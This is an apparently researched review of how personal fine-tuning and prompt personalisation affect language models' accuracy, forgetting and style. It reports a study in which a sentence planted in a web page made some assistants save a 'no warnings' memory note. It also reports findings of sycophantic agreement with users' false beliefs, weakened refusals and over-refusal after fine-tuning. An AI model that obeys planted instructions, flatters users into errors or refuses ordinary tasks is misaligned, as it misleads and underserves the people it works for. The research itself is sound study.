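| Natural mixture, 36% unknown | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Across all the runs, each unknown fact the model learned lowered accuracy slightly more than each known fact raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. When they replaced the unknown answers in the training set with "I don't know", the model answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8% however long they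 trained it.

That study used one model and only short answers. Kaplan and colleagues repeated it with three Qwen and Llama models, training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% in the smallest model, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. With ordinary instruction data, the drop was smaller, at 7.4 points from the peak and 2.6 from the starting level.

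Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of unfounded answering is the main cause. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Both sets trained the model to give answers it had no basis for, and both used some of its capacity, so neither effect can explain the difference. Accuracy fell more when the model's internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of the real ones, just as overlap determined the damage in the two-weight model.

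*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant. The names of Dana's customers and venues look like other names, so they are the more harmful kind of new fact. But 75 emails probably contain far fewer new facts than the 1,000 in Kaplan and colleagues' smallest test.

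Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on a fixed number of general assistant replies, varying the share of factual claims that the model already knew. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The biographies' factual claims were 51.8% correct when the training set contained only known claims, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were, so almost all of the drop had occurred by the halfway point. The model trained only on known claims also declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two, and it produced fewer correct claims in total. Some of its higher accuracy therefore came from not writing about people it knew little about.

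Personal fine-tuning can avoid much of this risk if the prompt in each training pair contains the facts used in the response. Becker and colleagues don't count a claim as something the model has to know if the prompt supplies it. The instruction in Dana's training pair mentions the peonies, the roses and the 14th, so the model doesn't have to produce them from memory. Training on raw text, as Liu and colleagues did with their ten authors, lacks this protection because the model has to predict each new name from the text before it.

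## How much do fine-tuned models lose?

After fine-tuning, a model typically gets wrong a few percent of the test questions it used to get right, though heavy training on a narrow task can cause far larger losses. Fine-tuning often harms a model's behaviour more than its knowledge, so the model may write much shorter answers or ignore instructions while its test scores barely change. Nobody seems to have published tests of a model's general knowledge after fine-tuning it on one person's writing, so any estimate for someone like Dana has to come from other kinds of training.

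### Counting the answers that change

The usual way to measure loss is to compare a model's average benchmark score before and after training, but this can hide lost answers when the model also gains new ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 68 afterwards. It may have lost two correct answers and gained none, or lost twelve and gained ten. The ten gains don't help a user who needed one of the twelve lost answers.

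Harmon and colleagues therefore count changes question by question. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong "forgetting", and the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer". Some of these changes are only luck, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly before training and guess wrongly afterwards. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. The wrong guesses then reveal how many lucky ones there were, and the forgetting to expect from luck alone is:

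(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example, the 30 wrong answers are spread over three wrong options, so about 10 of the right answers were lucky guesses. After training, the model gets 32% of questions wrong, so about 3.2 of those 10 would turn wrong by chance. If twelve answers changed from right to wrong, subtracting the 3.2 gives a corrected forgetting of 8.8%. The model knew only about 60 of the answers before training, so it lost roughly one in seven of them.

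The correction assumes that a model makes a new guess each time it is unsure. A model that always picks B when unsure would change fewer answers by luck, so the formula would subtract too much. INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, seems to have barely changed during its extra training, yet 1.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, so a loss of about 1% on this measure is probably not meaningful.

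### Losses by kind of training

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks that cover areas such as general knowledge, logic, language and mathematics. These are some of the results after the correction for luck, as shares of all the questions:

| Training | Model | Knew before | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a text predictor into an assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
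| Further training on code | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Further training on mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Small set of reasoning examples | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Small set of reasoning examples | Qwen2.5 32B | 74.3% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Large set of code reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Large set of mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

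The runs with a small set of examples come closest to the amount of data used in personal fine-tuning. In that test, the 7-billion-weight model's average rose by 1.4 points even though 7.7% of the answers went from right to wrong, so a conventional comparison of averages would have shown no loss. The larger model lost about half as much, and larger models also forgot less in most of the other comparisons.

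The losses also varied by subject. When Llama 3.1 8B became an assistant, it lost 25.3% of the answers in a category called culture but only 7.3% in mathematics. That category contains just two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general, but it does show that an overall figure can hide a large loss in one area.

In the worst cases, part of the loss came from how the models formatted their answers. Models fine-tuned on code reasoning often buried their answers in code, and some gave a number when the test required a letter. The grading program then marked correct answers as wrong.

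Earlier experiments found heavier losses. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) trained models on five instruction tasks in succession and tested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. According to Harmon and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects from law to medicine, dropped by about 10%, and forgetting got worse as the models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. Harmon and colleagues think such experiments differ in important ways from how developers train their models. That is probably right, but the results may still be relevant to personal fine-tuning, which is narrow like the tasks in those experiments. Its main advantage is that one person's emails amount to very little training.

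### Shorter answers and ignored instructions

Knowledge tests leave out much of what makes an assistant useful. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven assistants, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. They used 28 benchmarks to test what the models could do when prompted well, how they behaved by default, and how reliably they carried out instructions. The ordinary fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, about half of them legal or medical.

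The results are relative changes, so a score that falls from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. After ordinary fine-tuning on the legal material, the averages for each family of models included:

| Ability or habit | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the relevant points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
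| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because the models got worse at mathematics and code. The largest drop in performance in other languages was 29.4%, for Llama. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of knowledge but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests, so the knowledge test alone would not have shown the loss. Model size made no consistent difference, unlike in the study by Harmon and colleagues.

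Direct preference optimisation, the preference training that DITTO uses, lowered the scores by an average of less than 3% under matched conditions, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered them by 12.7%. DITTO might therefore cause less loss than ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison is only approximate because DITTO starts with a round of ordinary fine-tuning and relies on a handful of texts.

Some of these changes are what a user wants from personal fine-tuning. If Dana writes short, plain emails, shorter output with fewer bullet points is a success. The shorter output becomes a problem when she asks the same model for a detailed comparison of six venues and gets four sentences.

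Fine-tuning can lower test scores very quickly. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three assistants with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 questions about engineering or medicine, with answers only about 30 tokens long. Afterwards, scores on four tests that require a written answer had fallen by 35 points on average, while the MMLU score had fallen by 0.4 points. The difference arose because the researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, so the model never had to write anything.

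When a test required writing, the fine-tuned model wrote very little. On a test of following explicit instructions, the typical response fell from 190 words to 20, and typical solutions to mathematics problems fell from 242 words to 42. One prompt asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, encouraging them to vote. The original model wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence that wrongly began with a capital letter.

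The pass rate fell by at least 55 points for instructions about structure or particular content, such as a required ending, but by 11 for instructions about length, so length limits were not the main cause of failure. On questions the original models had answered correctly, fine-tuned models failed least often when their responses were within 25% of the original length.

Emails are also short, so a model trained on them could learn the same brevity. The effect should be weaker, because five passes over 75 emails amount to only 375 examples, compared with 9,600 here. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on emails and wants to use it for other work should still test it on long written answers, since the problem might not show up in a multiple-choice score.

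### Do adapters lose less?

The standard claim about LoRA is that low-rank updates acquire less new material than full fine-tuning but also disturb the model's existing behaviour less. The claim comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), and this summary of it comes from *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026).

Later work mostly supports the claim that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning lowered the average score on five general tests by 28.1 points, while LoRA lowered it by 13.7. But full fine-tuning also raised the share of new questions that the models could answer by 15.2 points, and LoRA raised it by only 5.1. LoRA therefore lost more general performance for each point it gained on the new questions. Thede and colleagues found that adapters with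 higher ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting, so a low rank seems to protect a model largely by limiting how much it learns.

LoRA's protection can still matter a lot. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports an extreme case from training GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, on a reasoning task. Before training, the model gave the actual next token in ordinary Wikipedia text a typical probability of about 7%. This was practically unchanged with LoRA but fell below 0.1% with full fine-tuning, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text. The model learned the task almost perfectly with both methods.

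LoRA doesn't always do better than full fine-tuning. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 adapter trained for nine epochs did significantly worse than a fully fine-tuned model on two coding benchmarks. The paper suggests that reasoning models may be unusually sensitive to small changes, or that the adapter was too small to learn what the data required.

The losses from adapters also vary enormously:

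- In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), an adapter that taught Qwen3-8B a specialised programming language lowered its MMLU score from 76.5% to 73.9%. Mathematics and general programming fell by less.
- In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter for using software tools lowered a Gemma model's score on 100 general questions from 84% to 67%. It had lost 21 answers and gained 4. A Qwen3 model trained at the same rank fell from 75% to 46%.

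The second study suggests that Qwen3 may have lost more knowledge than Gemma because its adapter contained a larger share of trainable weights (1.62% compared with 0.63%). That is only a guess from two models, and the test was small, with 100 questions. But the results are far enough apart to show that training only an adapter doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its knowledge. The amount of training, the adapter's rank and the choice of model all matter.

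### Adapters for one person

The most alarming result for a personal adapter comes from *User as Engram*, which invented 20 users and trained a rank-64 adapter on each user's personal facts, such as the name of a doctor. The model was a text predictor with 1.22 billion weights that had never been trained as an assistant. The study then measured the model's loss on ordinary web text unrelated to the users.

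It expressed this loss in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character and a higher number means worse prediction. The original model scored about 0.73, and the adapters raised this by an average of 1.784, to about 2.5. The typical probability the model gave each actual character therefore fell from 60% to about 18%. The increase in bits per byte ranged from 0.44 for the least affected user to 3.74 for the most affected. Two repeats with different random starting points gave average increases of 1.754 and 1.557, so the result wasn't specific to one run.

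However, this training was very heavy. The adapters had a high rank and were trained for 1,500 steps (per fact, according to the main text). Five passes over 75 emails would take only 375 steps, even at one email per step. The facts also had one-token answers, so the training pushed the model towards text that looks nothing like a web page. Another adapter in the same study, trained at rank 16 on 510 samples from other users, raised the loss by only 0.39. Quadrupling its rank made the damage 2.7 times as large.

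Another experiment tested whether the adapters helped with indirect questions, such as where the user should go for a heart check-up when the model has learned who their cardiologist is. On the 1.22-billion-weight model, accuracy fell by 13.3 points on average, and 85% of users got worse results than with no adapter. On four models with 3 to 8 billion weights that developers had already trained as assistants, accuracy rose by 8.8 to 21.7 points, and 0% to 20% of users got worse results.

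This is somewhat reassuring for Dana, who would start from an assistant. But the assistants got different, probably gentler training. The questions also tested only the facts each adapter had just learned, so a higher score was expected, and the model could have become worse at everything else without affecting it.

Wigbels and colleagues collected the web pages that 150 real people in Germany had visited, according to their Google search histories, and trained an adapter for each person on those pages. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards. Each adapter reduced the loss on unseen pages from the same person's history by 0.380 per token (using natural logarithms), which raised the typical probability of each token by 46%. Most of that gain also appeared on other people's pages, and the adapter fitted its own person's pages better by only 0.107.

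When the researchers tested the adapted models on multiple-choice questions by looking at which letter they preferred, the models did no better than chance. This doesn't establish a loss of knowledge, because the paper gives no letter score for the original model, which may have been just as bad. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' actual wording instead, the adapted models did better than the original, so the adapters had evidently taught them something. Accuracy rose from 50% to between 70% and 72% on a small set of control questions, and by about 7 points on the main knowledge test.

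These people had read the pages, not written them, so the study provides little evidence about style. Web pages are also full of general knowledge, unlike most people's emails, so the gain in accuracy is unlikely to carry over to an adapter trained on someone's sent folder.

Two other studies are closer in spirit to personal use:

- *COPE* (2026) adapted Qwen3-1.7B to a user through 51 rounds of feedback. The MMLU score went from 60.12 to 59.93, well within the margin of error, and mathematics and instruction-following didn't get worse either.
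- *InterviewSim* (2026) trained adapters to imitate people on the basis of their interviews. Compared with interview examples in the prompt, the adapters matched personality better (77.8% against 74.8%) but contradicted the facts more often (16.6% against 13.8%). This concerns facts about the person, not general knowledge.

None of these studies trained a model on one person's writing and then tested it on general questions. Liu and colleagues trained adapters on ten authors, but tested them only on style and on predicting more text by the same author. Someone could fill this gap cheaply by using the Panza recipe to train an adapter for each of twenty people on 75 of their emails, then counting the answers that change on a few thousand general questions, including some that require long written responses.

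Until someone tests this, the best guess is that after a short training run on a few dozen emails, a model will lose too little knowledge to notice in daily use, with a greater risk to long or carefully structured answers. The results from small reasoning sets and from *COPE* both support this. The guess is much less reliable with a high rank, dozens of epochs or a very small model.

### When a change of tone adds errors

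A model can also become less accurate without forgetting anything, if its new style encourages mistakes. The best evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies for two epochs. Four were open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, trained with LoRA, and the fifth was GPT-4o.

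The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after controlling for differences between the models and tests. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question.

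Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this well. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics test hardly changed, except that the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise tone. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten replies was not harmful in itself. The warm replies were somewhat shorter than the originals, but this accounted for little of the effect.

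The most likely explanation is that a warm tone goes together with agreeing and reassuring, and the model learned both. One person's writing could carry similar attitudes. Dana's emails to anxious customers are probably full of reassurance, and a model trained on them might tell a customer that the barn roof is fine when nobody has checked it. A person who writes blunt emails might even get a more accurate model. These are extrapolations from a general tone to one person's style, but they are a reason to test a personal model on questions where the honest answer is unwelcome, as well as on general knowledge.

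### Refusing harmful requests

Fine-tuning can also weaken an assistant's training to refuse dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can happen even when the fine-tuning data is harmless, perhaps partly because ordinary text contains few refusals. Dana's emails, for example, include no requests for help with making a weapon, and so no refusals of them.

The more recent results are mixed. Thede and colleagues found that preference training on legal material lowered the score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1% for Llama models and 1.1% for Qwen models. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models were less accurate than the originals but refused harmful requests about as often. Neither group trained a model on one person's writing.

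Models can also start refusing too much. After ordinary fine-tuning on the legal material, Gemma and Llama models became more likely to refuse harmless tasks that lacked some information, and their scores for attempting such tasks fell by 54.9% and 17.5%, respectively. For an email assistant with one user, this may be more troublesome than weaker refusals, because people often leave out details when they ask for a draft. Weaker refusals matter more to a company that hosts adapters for thousands of people, since it can't assume they all mean well.

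## Does adapting by prompt keep a model's answers accurate?

Adding personal text to a prompt can't make a model forget anything, but it can make answers less accurate while the text is there. With a strong model and a simple preference, the loss is usually a few percent. It can be much larger when the text contains a mistaken belief or a long history of conversations. Nearly all the evidence concerns stored beliefs, preferences and profiles. Samples of a person's writing probably do less harm.

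### What unchanged weights guarantee

Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights, so removing the personal text from the prompt restores the model's original behavior. It again computes p(answer | question), the probability of each answer given the question alone. While the personal text is in the prompt, the model instead computes p(answer | question, personal text), which can differ from p(answer | question).

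Anyone who wants the original model back also has to delete any saved notes, not just the pasted samples, because many assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models to summarise a web page in which he had planted a sentence for AI assistants to read. Two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, always saved a note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, although the user had only asked for a two-line summary. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved such a note.

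### Factual questions and irrelevant histories

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, tested whether a user's history can make a model's answers less accurate on questions that have nothing to do with the user. Their benchmark, PFQABench, uses long conversation histories of 500 users from an existing dataset. For each user, a search program found factual questions that resembled the user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. The researchers picked one of these per user and added one question that did require the history. They used half of the questions to develop a remedy and the other half for testing.

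One study tested three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and four ways of adding conversation history to the prompt, such as retrieving old conversations or summarising them in a profile. Accuracy on the study's factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%.

The main results don't include scores for the same questions without the chat history, so it is hard to tell how far accuracy fell. The drop was probably large, because accuracy was mostly around 80% with a version of the remedy that cancels the history's effect at one layer of the model. But the prompts may explain much of the drop. Most of them told the model to answer from the chat history, so the only reply that followed the instruction was that the history didn't contain the answer, and that counted as wrong. A prompt that tells the model to use someone's emails only for style doesn't create this problem.

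Sun and colleagues argue that personal history causes errors by pushing a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer, away from the correct fact. In their data, hidden states differed more from the unpersonalised ones when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This is weak evidence, because a wrong answer contains different words and would have a different hidden state whatever caused the error.

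They also simulated learning from a personalised teacher. Two small Llama models played students, and four larger models taught them the answers to 100 questions the students had got wrong. The students asked follow-up questions until satisfied, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had a user's history. However, the ordinary teachers were told to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised ones were told to answer concisely from the history. This difference in teaching style could explain some or all of the gap.

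The remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, changes the hidden state while the model is writing:

1. In advance, the researchers find a layer where adding the history strongly changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. At that layer, a small classifier estimates the risk, from 0 to 1, that the history is distorting the answer.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, the program subtracts the change that the history made to the hidden state. Otherwise it makes a smaller adjustment, towards factual answering if the risk is above 0.5 and towards using the history if it is below.

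These are the results when the history came from retrieved conversations:

| Model | Factual questions, history only | Factual questions, with steering | Personal questions, history only | Personal questions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 80.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 79.2% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |

With steering, factual accuracy ranged from 58.0% to 85.2% across the four ways of adding the history. In the teaching simulation, steering the personalised teachers raised the students' accuracy by an average of 7.0%.

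The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so customers can't use it on models they reach only through a company's service. The classifier may also have learned to separate general-knowledge questions from questions about the user instead of detecting risk, because its harmful examples were all the first kind and its harmless ones were all the second. If so, leaving out the history whenever a question isn't about the user might work nearly as well. Dana can do that by asking factual questions in a new chat with memory switched off.

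### Adding a single preference

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a stated preference, such as for concise answers, and counted the correct answers that became wrong when the preference was added. GPT-4.1 lost 5% of its correct answers, GPT-4o-mini lost 11.5%, and the small Mistral-7B lost 26%.

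Some of these losses occurred because models didn't name one of the lettered options, as the grading required, rather than because they got a fact wrong. Models did this more often with a preference in the prompt. For Llama-3-70B, an irrelevant preference caused about as much loss as a relevant one (5.5% against 5.6%), so part of the loss may come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt. Like the counts of answers lost after fine-tuning, these figures include some lucky guesses and leave out any answers gained.

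### Agreement with the user

Personal information can also make a model too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models profiles that included a user's age, job, health and preferences. An irrelevant profile lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by at most 4.3%, but it had a much bigger effect on neutrality. On a five-point scale for resisting the user's preferences, a profile lowered the score by 2.08 points and retrieved conversations lowered it by 0.56. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Asking the models to consider first whether they needed the personal information helped only partly.

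Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that a user profile didn't consistently make nine models agree with wrong answers to factual questions. Their agreement depended on whether the user challenged the model's answer. In debates, profiles made the models more open to the user's position, but in personal advice, profiles made most models more likely to question how the user had framed the problem.

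These profiles described the user's background and personality but made no claim about the answer. Results are worse when the stored text contains a false claim. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), placing a user's mistaken memory before a factual question cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%.

Summarising conversations into notes can add to the problem. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. Given the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 1.1% of science questions and 5.7% of moral ones. Given notes from three commercial memory systems, it switched on 2.6% to 3.7% of science questions and 18.1% to 41.2% of moral ones. Bensal and colleagues think the notes tend to include the user's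 claim but omit the assistant's correction. Accurate notes instead corrected 38% to 43% of wrong science answers.

Writing samples can contain false claims too. If Dana told a supplier by email that the barn holds 150 people when its licence allows 120, a model given that email as a sample may repeat the 150 in a new draft. It makes sense to choose samples without facts that could matter to the new task, or to correct any errors in those facts first.

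### Long and irrelevant context

Even a true and harmless sentence in a prompt can interfere with the answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put unrelated sentences before simple prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". In one example, adding "Computers are useful" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" relative to any word with an unchanged score to a third of what they were, although "Berlin" can still have the highest score.

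The interference comes partly from attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Some heads gave less weight to the question and more to the unrelated sentence, and they contributed less to the correct answer. Blocking about ten heads from using the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost on four other tasks. The main analysis used older models with at most 8 billion weights, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

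More distracting text can make a model's answers much less accurate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer cut a model's score on factual questions by 30% to 40%, though training on such cases reduced the drop to 10%. Distracting text also harms reasoning. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), GPT-4.1 got 26% of the steps right on one set of mathematical problems with one irrelevant statement, but 2% with fifteen. A model's existing knowledge gives some protection. When *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to each search result, accuracy held up on a task the model already did well and fell sharply on two others.

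A prompt's length alone can lower accuracy too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that two small models became much worse at solving problems within about 7,000 tokens, even though they could still find the relevant text. Dana's prompt is only a few hundred words, so length is a bigger concern for someone who pastes in years of email.

### When a good imitation is less accurate

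None of these experiments measured how samples of someone's writing affect factual accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' test on 400 everyday authors, which also compared the content of the imitations with that of the real texts. GPT-4o's similarity score was 0.77 with five samples and 0.76 without any. This suggests that the samples didn't distort the content, but a wrong date or price would barely change such a score.

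Imitation can still conflict with accuracy, because people write vaguely and make mistakes. *Who are you?* (2026) includes an imitation prompt that instructs the model to copy a person's typos, distinctive spelling and use of digits, but forbids it to invent facts about them. Copying "tmrw" is harmless, but a typo in a price makes the price wrong. Dana might also write "the barn takes 120" when it takes 120 only if the side doors stay open. A model that has learned to write like her may drop the condition too, which would make the draft sound more like her but less accurate.

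Cahyono's main experiment shows how much a taste for brevity can remove. It used 100 everyday questions where a good answer has to include certain critical points, such as a safety warning. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing at least one critical point in all five models:

| Model | No preference | Short answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
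| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. But short answers can still be safe. When asked where to run a generator in the rain, Gemini kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer. Cahyono tested a stated preference for brevity, but very short example emails could plausibly have a similar effect, since they also lead the model to be brief.

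### Answering first and restyling second

A simple remedy is for the model to answer without any personal style, then rewrite that answer to sound like the user. The style samples can't affect the first answer, so only the rewriting can introduce new errors. Okite and colleagues tested this with user preferences. For Llama-3-70B, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 5.6% to 1.1%. If the model gets 80% of questions right without a preference, it would get about 79% right with this method instead of 75.5%, ignoring any wrong answers that become right.

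The benefit varied more between models when an answer had to be both correct and in line with the preference. The share of previously correct answers that failed this test fell from 12.6% to 6.8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 20.9% to 18.1% for Llama-3-8B. All the questions were multiple choice, so a rewrite had to preserve only one letter, while rewriting an email means preserving many more details.

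Cahyono's version is closer to ordinary writing. The model first lists one to three points that the user must know, without seeing the user's profile, and then writes the answer with the profile. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than a one-line instruction never to omit important information and to mention any cuts. The instruction mostly made the models mention that something was missing. With Gemini, it reduced the share of answers with unannounced omissions from 54% to 5%, but the share lacking a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%.

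There is less evidence on whether restyling makes text sound like the person. *TWICE* (Jin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) drafted tweets in plain language and then rewrote them using sample posts and a description of the person's style. Human raters ranked the results slightly ahead of two alternatives, but the system also selected memories differently, so the two-step method may not explain the higher ranking.

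Suppose a customer asks Dana where to put a generator if it rains. She could first ask the model in a new chat, with memory off, for an accurate answer and a list of points the customer must know. Any relevant facts about the venue belong in this first request, but her sample emails don't. She could then paste the answer and her emails into a second prompt:

> Rewrite this answer in the style of my emails. Keep every number, date, condition and warning, even if I'd normally write less. Don't add any facts.

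The result might read, "Keep the generator outside, well away from doors and windows. Don't use it in the garage, even with the door open, because the fumes can kill." That is as short and direct as her other emails, and she can check it against the list before sending.

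## How can the loss be prevented or repaired?

Someone who trains a LoRA adapter can get the original model back by switching the adapter off. Protecting the model's other abilities while the adapter is on is harder. The most promising way is to mix general text, which the model can write itself, into the training data. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on one person's writing, so the best guide to how much they would weaken the style match is how much they slowed learning on other tasks.

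### Shorter and gentler training

The simplest remedy is to train less, by stopping when the validation loss stops falling and using a lower learning rate. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, a lower rate reduced forgetting even when training continued until the model had learned the new material as well as it did at a higher rate. But below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps with no further benefit.

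Lowering the rate without training for long enough mostly just teaches the model less. Prashant and colleagues saw this when they trained two models on the biographies of invented authors. Their own method, FINCH, applies the limit they derived on forgetting per step, by lowering the learning rate when the loss is high:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss), up to a fixed maximum

With a base rate of 0.00001, the learning rate is 0.000005 when the loss averages 4, and 0.00002 once it has fallen to 0.25. The rate times the square root of the loss is the same in both cases, so the limit on forgetting stays roughly constant.

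The table shows accuracy on questions about the invented authors and the average change, in points, on four general tests. Before training, the models got 53.5% and 52.8% of the author questions right.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, authors | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, authors | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
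| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across three kinds of training and both models, the general losses totaled 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, though average scores can hide lost answers. Qwen's stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right after training with FINCH, but the decline was smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

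FINCH has an advantage for style because it keeps unusual words in the training. A rival method that ignored high-loss words caused almost no forgetting in Qwen, but the model scored 53.8% on the author questions, so it learned almost nothing. The study compared FINCH with LoRA but didn't combine them, though FINCH's formula should also work for a LoRA adapter.

Training on fewer, selected examples is less promising for one person. *Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a selected 5% of the data beat training on all of it, with less forgetting. But the medical training set had 20,000 examples, so 5% was still 1,000. The method also favours typical examples, so it might drop the one email in which Dana breaks bad news.

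### Replay

Another approach is to penalise growth in the adapter's weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) makes this penalty adjustable. A stronger penalty preserves more of the old knowledge but leaves less room to learn, a trade-off that *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) also derives mathematically. However, a penalty on the weights discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones, which is why replay works on the model's outputs instead.

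In replay, the training program adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the person's texts + λ × loss on general text

λ sets how much the general text counts. The second term can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the adapted model's. With an adapter, the program can get the original predictions by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

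Developers rarely publish the text they trained a model on, but Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker for the start of a text, it produced text like what it had presumably been trained on originally, including the title of a medical trial, a piece about Cinderella and the first lines of a computer program.

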